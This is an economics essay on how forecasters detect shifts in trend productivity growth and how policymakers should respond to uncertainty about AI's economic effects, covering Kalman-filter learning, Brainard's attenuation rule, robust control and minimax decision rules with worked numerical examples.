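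If φ is 0.01, the gain is about 0.095, and the estimate takes about seven years to close half the gap after a permanent shift. If φ is 0.1, the gain is 0.27 and this takes just over two years. The faster rule also responds more to noise, so a single year 3 points above trend raises its estimate by 0.8 points.

Edge and colleagues ran the filter with a gain of 0.115, using only the data available at each date, and found that it closely matched how professional forecasts moved in both the 1970s and the 1990s, including the dips of 1997 and 2002. When they used revised data instead, the filter's estimates for the late 1990s rose steadily and no longer matched the forecasts. American forecasters had been learning at a reasonable speed from inaccurate early data. CBO was the exception at the peak, raising its estimate by 1.4 points between 1995 and 2001, while the filter's estimate rose by only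 0.8. CBO then lowered its estimate by half a point the following year.

The OBR looks worse by this standard. A filter that starts at 2.2 per cent in 2007, with growth of 0.5 per cent every year and the same gain of 0.115, falls to 1.0 per cent by 2017, a figure the OBR adopted in 2025. The OBR's March 2017 forecast was 1.8 per cent, about what the filter would have given in 2009. The comparison is a little unfair, because the OBR was forecasting five years ahead and had reasons to think a banking crisis would do temporary damage. Also, with the revised growth of 1.0 per cent, the filter falls only to about 1.35 per cent by 2017, above the forecast the OBR published that November.

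A published rule would still have helped outsiders understand the OBR's judgements. Thwaites and Christensen complain that nobody outside the OBR knows what makes it change its mind, and they suggest a yearly review before the forecast, with published conclusions. If the OBR also published what a simple filter implied, it would have to explain every year why it disagreed, which would have been uncomfortable by about 2013.

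Some researchers think better methods can shorten the delay. In *Following the Trend*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella use a model that extracts the common movement from many economic series and lets both long-run growth and the size of business cycles change over time. They report that it detects shifts quickly and reliably in real time, and they date the latest American slowdown to before the 2008 recession. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a paper from Australia's central bank, is less hopeful. It notes how quickly economists moved between very different views of long-run growth, and concludes that the trend changes often, is hard to identify as it happens, or both.

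No fixed gain is right for transformative AI. Three years after a 5-point jump in growth, a filter with a gain of 0.095 would have raised its estimate of trend growth by only 1.3 points, because the gain was estimated from decades with no comparable jump. The data do not determine the gain precisely even for ordinary times. One estimate that Edge and colleagues cite has a 90 per cent confidence interval that includes zero, and a gain of zero would mean that the trend never moves.

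Slow learning also affects the economy itself. In Edge and colleagues' model, if people recognise faster growth at once, long-term interest rates jump, and investment and employment fall sharply. If they learn gradually, investment and employment boom for a long time while rates creep up. The late 1990s looked more like gradual learning. Bond yields may therefore be slow to reflect an AI boom, because investors read the same noisy statistics as everyone else.

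### The American pickup since 2022

Forecasters now face the same problem with the rise in American productivity growth from 1.3 to 2.4 per cent a year. If Philip Luck is right that firms are mostly running down surplus staff from the pandemic, the pickup will end when the surplus is gone.

Luck's CSIS paper, *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, starts with growth accounting. Compared with 2013–19, the growth of labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year, output growth has barely changed, and capital has grown more slowly. Luck attributes the whole rise in TFP growth to this slowdown in labour input, which leaves a slightly negative contribution from technology. This is weak evidence against a role for technology, because a technology that let firms produce the same output with fewer hours would leave the same pattern in the accounts.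 Luck accepts that technology can cause hours to fall, but points out that a boom in labour-saving technology should have made capital grow faster, not slower.

His other evidence is better. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. It rose by 0.07 per cent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 per cent. The gap is striking, although a single year of such data is noisy.

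Luck also compares the present with the 1990s, when output grew by about 5 per cent a year against a norm of 3 per cent. Today output growth is ordinary and hours are falling, as they did after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. He does not think the present resembles the quiet early years of the personal computer either, because hours were still rising from 1987 to 1995.

In the most direct test, Luck compared industries and found that none of his six measures of AI exposure explained the pickup. One measure draws on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. The number of surplus workers an industry kept through 2021 did predict how much it cut growth in hours worked after 2022, even in regressions that included an AI measure.

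This is good evidence against a large AI effect up to 2024, when the detailed industry data on productivity end, but it is not evidence about 2025 or 2026. Economists who see an AI effect in the figures, such as Imas, rely on newer data. Like Luck, Carollo and colleagues doubt that AI explains the pickup, but the older causes they point to, unlike surplus staff, would not necessarily fade.

The pickup isn't yet distinguishable from chance under the rule for detecting shifts. An extra 1.1 points a year must last nearly five years to be detected, and by early 2026 it had lasted a little over four. The evidence is weaker still after allowing for noise in the 2013–19 average. But forecasters can revise their estimates before the shift is statistically significant. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.115, starting at 1.3 per cent and given four years of 2.4 per cent growth, would now produce an estimate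 of about 1.7 per cent. A forecaster persuaded by Luck should choose a lower estimate, and one persuaded by Imas should choose a higher one.

Luck's warning of $2.2 trillion in extra federal borrowing assumes that the whole labour adjustment reverses. If half of it does, his figure is $1.1 trillion. Both figures are right only if the forecast includes the whole pickup in growth. In a simple 25-year average, four years of growth 1.1 points faster raise the trend by less than 0.2 points, so losing that increase would add about $500 billion to borrowing. The amount could be higher or lower depending on how CBO weights the years.

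Van Reenen reports a pickup in Britain too, where output per worker has grown by 1.6 per cent a year since Labour came to power in July 2024, compared with 0.3 per cent in the previous decade. If British growth is as noisy as American growth, a difference of 1.3 percentage points takes more than three years to detect. The underlying figures have also been unreliable. Official data showed output per hour falling by 0.5 per cent in the year to mid-2025. Thwaites and Christensen replaced the faulty employment survey with tax records and found that it had risen by 1.6 per cent.

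Luck proposes spending money on statistics. He supports the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would expand federal data collection on AI and require a yearly report on its effects on the labour force. In the detection formula, halving the noise would cut the time needed to detect a half-point shift from 23 years to 6. No survey could halve the noise for the whole economy, because most of it comes from real booms and slumps. Detailed figures by firm and industry could help more, because researchers could use them to compare heavy and light users of AI in the same year, when both face the same boom or slump.

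## Does uncertainty mean that policy should respond less?

Better evidence on AI and growth may take years to arrive, and ministers and central banks have to act in the meantime. Uncertainty about how well a remedy works is usually a reason to respond less, but uncertainty about the size of the problem is not. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) makes this distinction, though people usually cite it to support the broader belief, common among policymakers, that they should do less whenever they are unsure.

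### When only the problem is uncertain

Suppose a policymaker wants to close a gap, such as a shortfall of output below potential. Without any action the gap will be u. Each unit of policy x closes b of it, so the remaining gap is u − bx. Using the policy also has a cost, which λ measures:

loss = (u − bx)² + λx²

Because the loss is quadratic, a gap of 2 is four times as bad as a gap of 1, and overshooting is as bad as falling short by the same amount.

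Start with a policymaker who knows b but is unsure of u, which has mean ū and variance v. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

expected loss = (ū − bx)² + v + λx²

The policymaker cannot change v, so v does not affect the best choice of x, which is bū ÷ (b² + λ). If ū, b and λ all equal 1, the best x is 0.5, whether u is certain to be 1 or equally likely to be −4 or 6. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved it in the 1950s. Uncertainty still raises the loss. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) cites a model of the euro area in which noisy data raise the loss from 1.03 to 1.60, although the best rule stays the same except that it uses estimates.

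Under certainty equivalence, a minister with a quadratic loss should act on the mean, which is a problem if the official forecast is a median. In the invented beliefs used earlier to compare forecasts, the median effect of AI on annual growth was 0.1 percentage points and the mean was about 0.36. A minister who acted on the median would prepare for less than a third of the effect that the theorem calls for. The minister doesn't need to estimate a variance, but still needs to estimate the probability of explosive growth, because the mean depends on it.

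### When the remedy is uncertain

Now suppose the policymaker knows u but is unsure of b, which has mean m and variance s². The uncertainty now grows with the size of the response:

expected loss = (u − mx)² + s²x² + λx²

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives Brainard's rule:

x = mu ÷ (m² + s² + λ)

A larger s² makes the response smaller, which economists call attenuation. The table keeps u, m and λ at 1.

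| Variance of the effect (s²) | Best response | Expected loss | Expected loss if the policymaker ignores the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.50 |

A variance of 0.5 is a lot of uncertainty. If b follows a bell curve, there is an 8 per cent chance that the policy makes the problem worse. But the best response falls only from 0.50 to 0.40, and it never reaches zero however large the variance is. A policymaker who ignores the uncertainty does only slightly worse at this variance. The loss from doing nothing is always 1.00, and ignoring the uncertainty leads to a larger loss than that only when s² is above 2.

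When using the policy carries no penalty (λ = 0), the rule simplifies to making a fraction m² ÷ (m² + s²) of the response that would be right under certainty. If the standard deviation of the effect is half its mean, that fraction is 80 per cent. If the two are equal, it is 50 per cent. Measured uncertainty about the effects of interest rates has tended to be smaller than this. Vansteenberghe reports that Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin found that uncertainty reduced the response by only 2.5 per cent, which in the simple formula corresponds to a standard deviation of about a sixth of the mean. Two other studies from the same period also found little effect. But Brian Sack, using a model with fewer restrictions, found that parameter uncertainty could explain a considerable part of the Federal Reserve's gradual approach.

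Attenuation is often confused with gradualism, which means getting to the same place in small steps. Brainard warned against this, in a passage quoted by Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*. The response should shrink towards the policy whose effects are best understood, which need not be last period's policy. Call that policy x₀. The rule becomes

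x = (mu + s²x₀) ÷ (m² + s² + λ)

If x₀ is 1 and s² is 0.5, the best response is 0.60, more than the 0.50 that would be right under certainty. There are separate arguments for moving slowly. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model*, for example, extends Brainard's model over time and finds that gradual adjustment is optimal. But leaving a tax rate or an interest rate alone is cautious in Brainard's sense only if people know what effect the current rate will have, and they may not know that in an economy that AI is changing quickly.

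Brainard also found that a policymaker with several uncertain instruments should generally use all of them, even to hit one target, because independent errors partly cancel, as they do when savings are spread across shares. With λ at zero and s² at 0.5, the justified response is 0.67 with one instrument and a total of 0.80 with two whose errors are independent. Williams (2013), of the Federal Reserve, instead recommends using the least uncertain instrument to its limit before turning to others. That is right if the first instrument's effect is known almost exactly, as central bankers might think of ordinary interest rates compared with bond purchases, but it is harder to defend when every instrument has uncertain effects.

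### Exceptions

Brainard's own article allowed for one exception, which arises when the strength of the remedy is correlated with the size of the problem. If c is the covariance between b and u, the rule is

x = (mu + c) ÷ (m² + s² + λ)

where u now stands for the mean of the problem. With s² at 0.5, a covariance of 0.25 brings the response back to 0.50, cancelling the attenuation exactly. A covariance of 0.5 raises it to 0.60, and one of −0.25 cuts it to 0.30. A policy that works best when things are worst is a form of insurance, so it pays to hold more of it.

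Uncertainty about how long a problem will last is another exception. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank unsure about the persistence of inflation may do best to respond more aggressively. Roger Craine had reached a similar result in 1979. Suppose, in a two-period example, that the policymaker knows b is 1, and that a share ρ of whatever gap remains this year carries over into next year. If ρ is 0.5 for certain, the best response is 0.56 (1.25 ÷ 2.25). If ρ still averages 0.5 but has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best response rises to 0.60 (1.5 ÷ 2.5). Because ρ multiplies the remaining gap, closing more of the gap now reduces uncertainty about next year's gap. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, applied this to the euro area and concluded that such uncertainty calls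 for raising interest rates earlier.

Policymakers also have to use an instrument to learn what it does. The precision of an estimate of b rises with the square of the dose, so halving the dose quadruples the number of trials needed to learn the same amount. Volker Wieland showed that a central bank could therefore gain from acting more strongly than it otherwise would. Lars Svensson and Noah Williams later found, in a general framework, that learning could be valuable but that experimenting deliberately in order to learn added little. A central bank has only one economy to experiment on, but a labour ministry can try a retraining scheme in twenty towns and compare them with twenty others, which gives it most of the information without a large national commitment.

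The most damaging exception for central banks comes from expectations. Dupraz and colleagues accept that a central bank unsure of its power should do less if the public's inflation expectations stay put, but they then let the public anticipate the caution. Suppose that uncertainty justifies three quarters of the full response, and that each percentage point on the real interest rate moves inflation by one point. A shock that everybody sees coming calls for a cut of 1 point. The bank plans to cut by 0.75 points, which would leave inflation 0.25 points below target. Firms foresee this and lower their expectations by 0.25 points, so the full response rises to 1.25 points and the bank cuts by 0.94. Inflation would still fall 0.31 points short, so expectations fall again. This continues until the bank cuts by a full point and inflation is a third of a point below target. If the bank had ignored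 its doubts, it would have made the same cut and expected to hit the target.

Dupraz and colleagues call this a cautiousness bias, and it affects central banks that make a new decision at each meeting. If a bank could commit in advance, it would respond fully to foreseen shocks and hold back only on surprises. For banks that can't commit, Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing central bankers who worry less about uncertainty than the public does. The result applies less outside monetary policy, because a retraining course is no less effective when people expected a small one.

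When several parameters are uncertain, there is no general rule for whether policy should respond more or less. Planning for the worst case, which does not require probabilities, often leads to a stronger response than policymakers would choose under certainty.

### How central bankers have used the idea

Alan Blinder brought Brainard's result to central bankers in a late-1990s book, after serving as vice chair of the Federal Reserve. He recommended "a little stodginess". By 2006 he had conceded that the result had exceptions, but he kept his advice: "There is no Brainard conservatism theorem. Yet I still believe what I wrote."

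Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in 2018 that a doctor unsure of a medicine's potency should "start with a somewhat smaller dose" (quoted in slides by Dupraz and colleagues, 2023). In 2019 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps", which is about moving gradually as much as responding less. But Ben Bernanke pointed out in 2008 that Brainard's caution is not always appropriate, according to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023).

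The argument continues. In an April 2026 speech, *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges*, the bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, listed Brainard's principle among its guides. He described the principle as gradualism, but made an exception for cases where it is uncertain how persistent inflation will be. He added that reacting slowly could make expectations harder to manage. He invoked the principle again in May, in *Monetary policy in a time of heightened uncertainty*. A critic in the trade publication Basis Point Insight objected, in *Hasn't Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?*, that markets may take visible caution as a sign that the bank will tolerate persistent inflation. Malhotra had largely granted this point, but his answer was clearer communication, whereas Dupraz and colleagues would have the bank respond more fully.

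According to Brookings' *Comments on "The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History"* (2013), Christina and David Romer blame the Federal Reserve's weak responses in the 1930s and 1970s on excessive humility about what monetary policy could achieve. In Brainard's terms, that humility is an underestimate of m, not a proper allowance for s². With λ at 1, a policymaker who wrongly believes that m is 0.2 responds by only 0.19, even with no uncertainty.

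### AI as an uncertain problem

Much of policymakers' uncertainty about AI is about how large the problem or opportunity will be. In a July 2026 speech on AI and energy prices, *Navigating economic shocks*, Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson said AI would probably raise the growth of potential output, but stressed that the timing was critical. AI could raise inflation if spending on data centres comes first, or lower it if productivity gains do. He also found the effect on the natural rate of interest hard to predict.

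In the standard model these uncertainties are additive. They change the size of the gap, but not how far a given change in interest rates moves it. Swanson (2000), in *On Signal Extraction and Non-Certainty-Equivalence in Optimal Monetary Policy Rules*, made this point during the productivity boom of the 1990s, when the Federal Reserve was asking whether trend growth had shifted. Policymakers should therefore form their best estimate of potential output and act on it in full. Swanson adds that when one indicator becomes noisier, they should give it less weight and other indicators more. Someone who saw only the response to the noisy indicator might wrongly conclude that policy was responding less overall.

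A central bank may still have good reason to hold interest rates steady. If AI seems equally likely to raise or lower inflation, and by the same amount, the mean of u is zero, and so is the best response, because it follows from the bank's estimate. But if evidence moves that estimate away from zero, uncertainty about potential output gives the bank no reason to respond by less than the estimate implies.

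### AI and uncertain remedies

Brainard's result does apply where AI changes how well policies work. An extra penny on income tax would raise less than past figures suggest if wages became a smaller share of national income. A half-point rise in borrowing costs might have little effect on companies racing to build data centres, or it might cause a sharp fall in a stock market full of AI shares.

Suppose a ministry wants to use retraining to get 10,000 displaced workers into lasting jobs, and 40 of every 100 trainees in past schemes got a lasting job they would not otherwise have had. Leaving cost aside, the ministry would fund 25,000 places. If AI makes the success rate uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, Brainard's rule gives 20,000 places. With a standard deviation of 40 points, it gives 12,500.

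Those smaller numbers assume that too many jobs would be as bad as too few, which is reasonable for inflation but odd for retraining. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 20 or 60 in every 100. A ministry that cared only about falling short, and had unlimited money, would fund 50,000 places. Real budgets are limited, so the sensible number is lower, but because of the cost rather than the uncertainty.

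The correlation between the need for a policy and its effectiveness also affects how much caution the policy deserves. Retraining may work worst when AI displaces the most people, because the jobs that trainees prepare for may disappear too. This negative covariance calls for an even smaller programme than the basic rule gives. A tax on profits could have a positive covariance, because if AI shifts income from wages to profits, the tax's base grows as revenue from wages falls. A government worried about its revenue could then rely on such a tax more heavily than its average yield would suggest, provided that companies could not easily move their profits abroad.

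### No reason to forecast zero

None of this justifies leaving AI out of a forecast. In Brainard's rule, the forecaster supplies u, and whoever chooses x allows for s². Forecasting a larger effect of AI on growth isn't more dangerous in the way that a larger dose of medicine is.

If forecasters also lower their estimates out of caution, uncertainty reduces the response twice. With s² at 0.5, the rule cuts the response by a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.40. If the forecaster has also cut u by a fifth, the response falls to 0.32. A forecast of zero makes the response zero, even for a policy whose effects are well understood.

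### The missing variance

The main weakness of Brainard's rule as a guide to transformative AI is that it needs a value for s². *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, from the Bank of England, notes that his analysis covers risks to which a policymaker can attach probabilities. Given a stable economy and plenty of data, an economist can estimate both the effect of a policy and the margin of error, but that margin doesn't cover doubt about whether the model has the right form.

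*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) restates the problem in modern statistical terms and observes that Brainard considered sampling uncertainty, which comes from limited data. More data of the same kind would reduce it. But fifty years of figures on how investment responds to interest rates give the margin of error only for the economy that produced them, not for one in which AI does much of the work. Dupraz and colleagues likewise note that uncertainty shrinks over time only if the central bank learns about the economy faster than the economy changes.

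Without a value for s², the rule gives little guidance on how far to hold back. Two finance ministers could use the same formula and forecast, but if one assumed a value of 0.1 and the other assumed 4, the first could justify a response nearly three times as large (0.48 compared with 0.17). Assuming too low or too high a value increases the expected loss. If the policymaker assumes 0.5 and the true value is 4, the expected loss is 1.16, which is worse than doing nothing. If the policymaker assumes 4 and the true value is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.73, when 0.52 was possible.

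## What would planning for the worst case recommend?

Planning for the worst case needs no probabilities, so a policymaker can use it without the missing variance that Brainard's rule requires. The policymaker works out the largest loss each policy could lead to and chooses the policy whose largest loss is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended this rule, known as minimax, in 1950 for cases where the odds are unknown or don't exist.

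Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, illustrates planning for the worst case with an old puzzle. A hiker walks a mile into a dense forest from a straight road, takes a nap, and wakes up with no idea which way the road lies. If the hiker walks a mile in any direction and then circles the starting point, they are sure to reach the road within 7.28 miles (1 + 2π). The route with the shortest worst-case distance reaches it within about 6.40 miles, and the hiker can choose that route without knowing how likely the road is to lie in each direction.

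The hiker knows that the road must touch a particular circle, but nobody knows the corresponding limits on what AI could do to growth. A finance minister or anyone else who plans for the worst case therefore has to decide how bad that case is.

### A game against a harmful opponent

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into economics from engineering. They start with a single model that the policymaker mostly trusts and imagine an opponent who distorts it to do as much harm as possible, but who is penalized for each distortion. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* presents this as a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

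In Brainard's problem, the opponent adds w to the remaining gap, u − bx, and pays θ for each unit of w²:

loss = (u − bx + w)² + λx² − θw²

The policymaker chooses x to make this small, knowing that the opponent will then choose w to make it large. If θ is above 1, the most harmful distortion is

w = (u − bx) ÷ (θ − 1)

Putting this back into the loss gives

loss = (θ ÷ (θ − 1)) × (u − bx)² + λx²

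The policymaker therefore acts as if losses from the gap were multiplied by θ/(θ − 1). With u, b and λ all equal to 1 and θ equal to 2, the multiplier is 2 and the best response rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Because the loss grows with the square of the gap, the opponent can do more damage when the gap is already wide, so the policymaker does better by closing more of it.

Like insurance, the stronger response does slightly worse if the original model is right, with a loss of 0.56 instead of 0.50, and better if the opponent's distortion (w = 0.33) is real, with a loss of 0.89 instead of 0.94. If the model is wrong by the same amount in the helpful direction, the robust policymaker does too much and loses 0.44 instead of 0.28.

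The ordinary rule would recommend the same response of 0.67 for a gap of 1.33, which is the original gap plus the distortion. A robust policymaker thus behaves like an ordinary one who has received a gloomier forecast. As with Brainard's rule, the forecaster should leave the caution to the policymaker. If the forecaster published 1.33 and the policymaker then applied robust control, the response would be 0.89 instead of 0.67.

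If using the policy costs nothing (λ = 0), the policymaker already closes the whole gap, and the best response is the same at every price. Uhlig (2015), discussing a paper by Hansen and Sargent, describes a similar case in which this kind of doubt doesn't change the decision.

### How large a distortion to fear

The penalty θ would be as arbitrary as a made-up variance without evidence behind it. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent tie it to how easily someone could distinguish the distorted model from the original using historical data. A policymaker should take seriously the distortions that could easily have gone undetected in that data, and can ignore those that would have been detected long ago.

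The usual measure is the detection error probability, the chance that a statistician deciding which of two models produced a set of data picks the wrong one. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* defines it as the average of two error rates, the rate of choosing the distorted model when the original is true and the rate of choosing the original when the distorted one is true. It is 50 per cent when the data don't help tell the models apart and near zero when the data clearly distinguish them.

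For a lasting change of w percentage points in annual growth, with yearly noise of 1.2 points as before and n years of data, the formula is

detection error probability = Φ(−w√n ÷ 2.4)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table uses 25 years of data and the example above, treating the gap as a shortfall in annual growth.

| Price θ | Best response | Distortion feared | Detection error probability |
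|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.50 | none | 50% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.11 pp | 41% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 pp | 24% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 pp | 15% |
| 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.83 pp | 4% |

A policymaker who wants protection against every distortion with a detection error probability of at least 10 per cent should plan for a shortfall of about 0.6 points, and the best response is then about 0.81. The choice of 10 per cent is still a judgement, but people can more easily debate how far 25 years of data could mislead them than the right value of θ, which has no meaning outside the model. Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* recommends using detection error probabilities to keep the amount of robustness plausible.

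### Transformative AI is too far from the baseline

The AI effects in official forecasts are well within the range that robust control covers. A lasting change in growth of 0.1 percentage points has a detection error probability of 42 per cent, and for a change of 0.2 points the probability is 34 per cent. A change of 5 points is far too large for robust control to cover. If growth had been 5 points faster throughout the past 25 years, the chance of mistaking it for ordinary growth would be less than one in a trillion trillion, so a policymaker who uses the detection test would exclude such a change.

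Lowering the penalty on distortions does not bring transformative AI back into the analysis. In the example, the feared distortion stays below 1 percentage point at every penalty above 1. At any penalty below 1, the opponent gains more from each distortion than the penalty takes away, so the possible loss is unlimited whatever the policymaker does, and the method gives no answer.

The detection test also uses only past data. A model in which growth follows the old trend until 2030 and then abruptly rises or falls by 5 percentage points fits that data exactly as well as the baseline does, so policymakers cannot use the data to decide how large a future break to prepare for.

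A transformative shift therefore needs a separate model, with its own account of wages, profits, tax receipts and interest rates. Vansteenberghe quotes a more general warning from Andrew Levin and John Williams, who wrote in 2003 that the robustness of rules built around one reference model "may be somewhat illusory", because policymakers face much more uncertainty about models than such rules allow for.

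In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Christopher Sims similarly objected that economists studying monetary policy were applying robust control to minor doubts about their models' coefficients while assuming away more important ones. His examples included the risk of a deflationary spiral and the limit on how far interest rates can fall below zero. Seven years later, the Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero and had to find other tools. A finance ministry would make the same mistake if it applied robust control to a baseline with 1.8 per cent growth and then described its budget as robust to AI.

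### Judging by the worst odds

A policymaker with several separate models needs a way to choose when nobody knows how likely each one is. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided one in 1989, known as maxmin expected utility. The decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each option by whichever distribution is worst for it:

value of an option = lowest expected utility across all the distributions in the set

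Suppose one ticket pays £100 if AI causes a boom by 2035 and another pays £100 if it does not. Someone with no idea of the odds might be indifferent between the tickets, yet prefer to choose by tossing a coin, because the toss guarantees an even chance of winning whether or not the boom happens. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow this preference, which expected utility theory rules out. Hansen and Sargent explain in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that the axioms allow people to like mixtures that reduce their exposure to unknown odds. The axioms also require that combining two options with the same lottery with known odds never changes which option a person prefers.

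Hansen and Sargent distinguish two doubts that a budget office would have about AI. The first, ambiguity, is about how much weight to give each model, such as Acemoglu's task-based formula or a model of explosive growth. The second, misspecification, is the suspicion that each model is itself wrong. An office that has settled on Acemoglu's formula may still have this second doubt if it distrusts the figure for adoption. Robust control around a single model deals only with misspecification.

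Sims also thought policymakers should not choose this way, because it violates the sure-thing principle. According to that principle, anyone who would prefer one option to another whether or not some event happens should also prefer it before finding out. People who violate it can end up accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets certain to lose money.

The two tickets show how this can happen. Suppose a minister owns both and believes only that the chance of a boom is between 20 and 60 per cent. At the worst odds for each ticket, the first is worth £20 and the second £40. A minister who considers each offer separately would sell the first for £21 and the second for £41, giving up a certain £100 for £62. If the minister valued both tickets using the same probability, the values would add up to £100.

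Governments are prone to this because different departments make different decisions. The officials who forecast revenue might plan for AI that adds nothing to growth, while those who plan unemployment benefits prepare for AI that replaces millions of workers. Each plan is prudent on its own, but together they could insure against a combination of events that neither group expects. A minister who compared whole budgets would avoid this.

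Barlevy replies that no rule of rationality requires people to dislike these results, and that people who maximise expected utility are also vulnerable to some kinds of Dutch book. When experimenters offer bets with unknown odds, many people avoid them in ways that no single probability can explain. He concludes that the choice between the approaches is a matter of taste. This defends a hiker's choice better than a minister's, because a minister chooses on behalf of people with other tastes.

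Sims did see a use for minimax. A policymaker can work out what beliefs would justify the worst-case policy, and then ask whether any reasonable person holds them. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, did this for four models that the European Central Bank used. Full insurance against choosing the wrong model lowered average performance only moderately, but the beliefs needed to justify it put heavy weight on one of the four models.

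### Does robustness call for a stronger response?

In the worked example, robust control led to a stronger response, whereas Brainard's uncertainty about the remedy led to a weaker one. Most early applications of robust control to interest rates also recommended stronger responses. *Robust Monetary Policy under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) used a two-equation model of the American economy and found this in most but not all of the cases it examined.

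Marc Giannoni reached a similar result for a central bank that cares about both inflation and output. Barlevy explains it with a simplified version in which

inflation = k × output gap + shock

Suppose the bank wants inflation and the output gap to be zero and dislikes misses on each equally. If k is 1 and a shock raises inflation by 1 point, the bank does best to accept inflation of 0.5 and an output gap of −0.5. If k could be as low as 0.5, lowering inflation by the same amount might require a much larger fall in output. The robust plan prepares for that case, with inflation of 0.8 and an output gap of −0.4. It keeps output closer to target but lets inflation rise further, so whether the policy counts as aggressive depends on which target one looks at.

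When Barlevy applied minimax to Brainard's own problem, the response was often no stronger than under certainty. His result applies to the retraining ministry that wants to get 10,000 people into lasting jobs, if cost again doesn't matter and too many jobs would be as bad as too few. If the ministry knows only the range of possible success rates, it should choose the number of places that makes the errors at the two ends of the range equal, which is 10,000 divided by the midpoint.

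| Possible success rates | Robust number of places |
|---|---|
| 40% for certain | 25,000 |
| 20% to 60% | 25,000 |
| 20% to 80% | 20,000 |
| 10% to 50% | 33,300 |
| 1% to 79% | 25,000 |
| −1% to 81% | 0 |

Uncertainty makes no difference if the range is symmetrical around 40 per cent, as long as the scheme cannot do harm. It makes the scheme smaller if the results might be much better than expected, and larger if they might be much worse. In the last row the scheme could slightly reduce the number of people in work, so offering any places would make the worst case worse than doing nothing. Lowering the bottom of the range by 2 percentage points, from 1 to −1, cuts the scheme from 25,000 places to none. Barlevy concedes that this has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect".

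He traces the stronger responses elsewhere to asymmetries in the economy. Sargent, for example, studied a policymaker who did not know how long shocks would last. Söderström found that this doubt can strengthen the response even without worst-case planning, because long-lasting shocks do more damage than short ones. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that whether worst-case planning strengthens or weakens the response depends on the kind of doubt. In their model of the American economy, guarding against unspecified errors made interest rate policy more aggressive, while guarding against errors in the model's dynamics made it less aggressive.

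According to Vansteenberghe, Alexei Onatski and Noah Williams suspected that the aggressive rules came from giving too much weight to doubts about slow movements in the economy. That may be a fair criticism for ordinary monetary policy, but the emphasis could be right for AI, because a change in trend growth is a slow movement and the one policymakers know least about.

### The edge of the list

The retraining table also illustrates an objection by the economist Lars Svensson. In *Robust Control Made Simple* (2000), he used a simple model of inflation to show that the worst model lies on the edge of the set the policymaker assumes. The policy therefore depends on where the policymaker sets that edge, even though the models there may be extremely unlikely. In the table, raising the highest possible success rate from 60 to 80 per cent removes 5,000 places, even if nobody expects 80 per cent.

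Barlevy answers that people who cannot assign probabilities have no grounds for calling the worst case unlikely. He adds that a policy designed for the worst case usually works well in similar cases too. His first point is correct, but the ministry can't use it to decide whether its range should end at 60 or 80 per cent. For AI, where the range ends could determine the recommendation, since the published possibilities run from almost no effect to infinite income.

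Svensson also objected that the policymaker in his example commits to one rule forever, when it would be better to watch the economy and learn. The objection matters less in practice because governments can revise the range every year, though it matters more for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a permanent tax cut.

Central banks have sometimes reasoned similarly without doing the mathematics. In 2003 the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to an unusually low level and held them there, partly because it feared that deflation could leave the economy stuck. Donald Kohn, a senior Fed official, later compared this kind of insurance to robust control. The deflation did not arrive, and the economist John Taylor later argued that the low rates had helped to inflate the housing bubble, which would mean the insurance was very costly.

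### Three plans for AI

In this example, a government must choose a budget plan without knowing whether AI will do little or cause a boom. It can assume no AI effect, assume a boom and spend the proceeds in advance, or hedge, for example by making some tax cuts now and postponing others. The losses below are invented. A plan's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any plan could have achieved in the same future.

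| Plan | Loss if AI does little | Loss if AI booms | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no AI effect | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Assume a boom | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Hedge | 13 | 2 | 13 | 3 |

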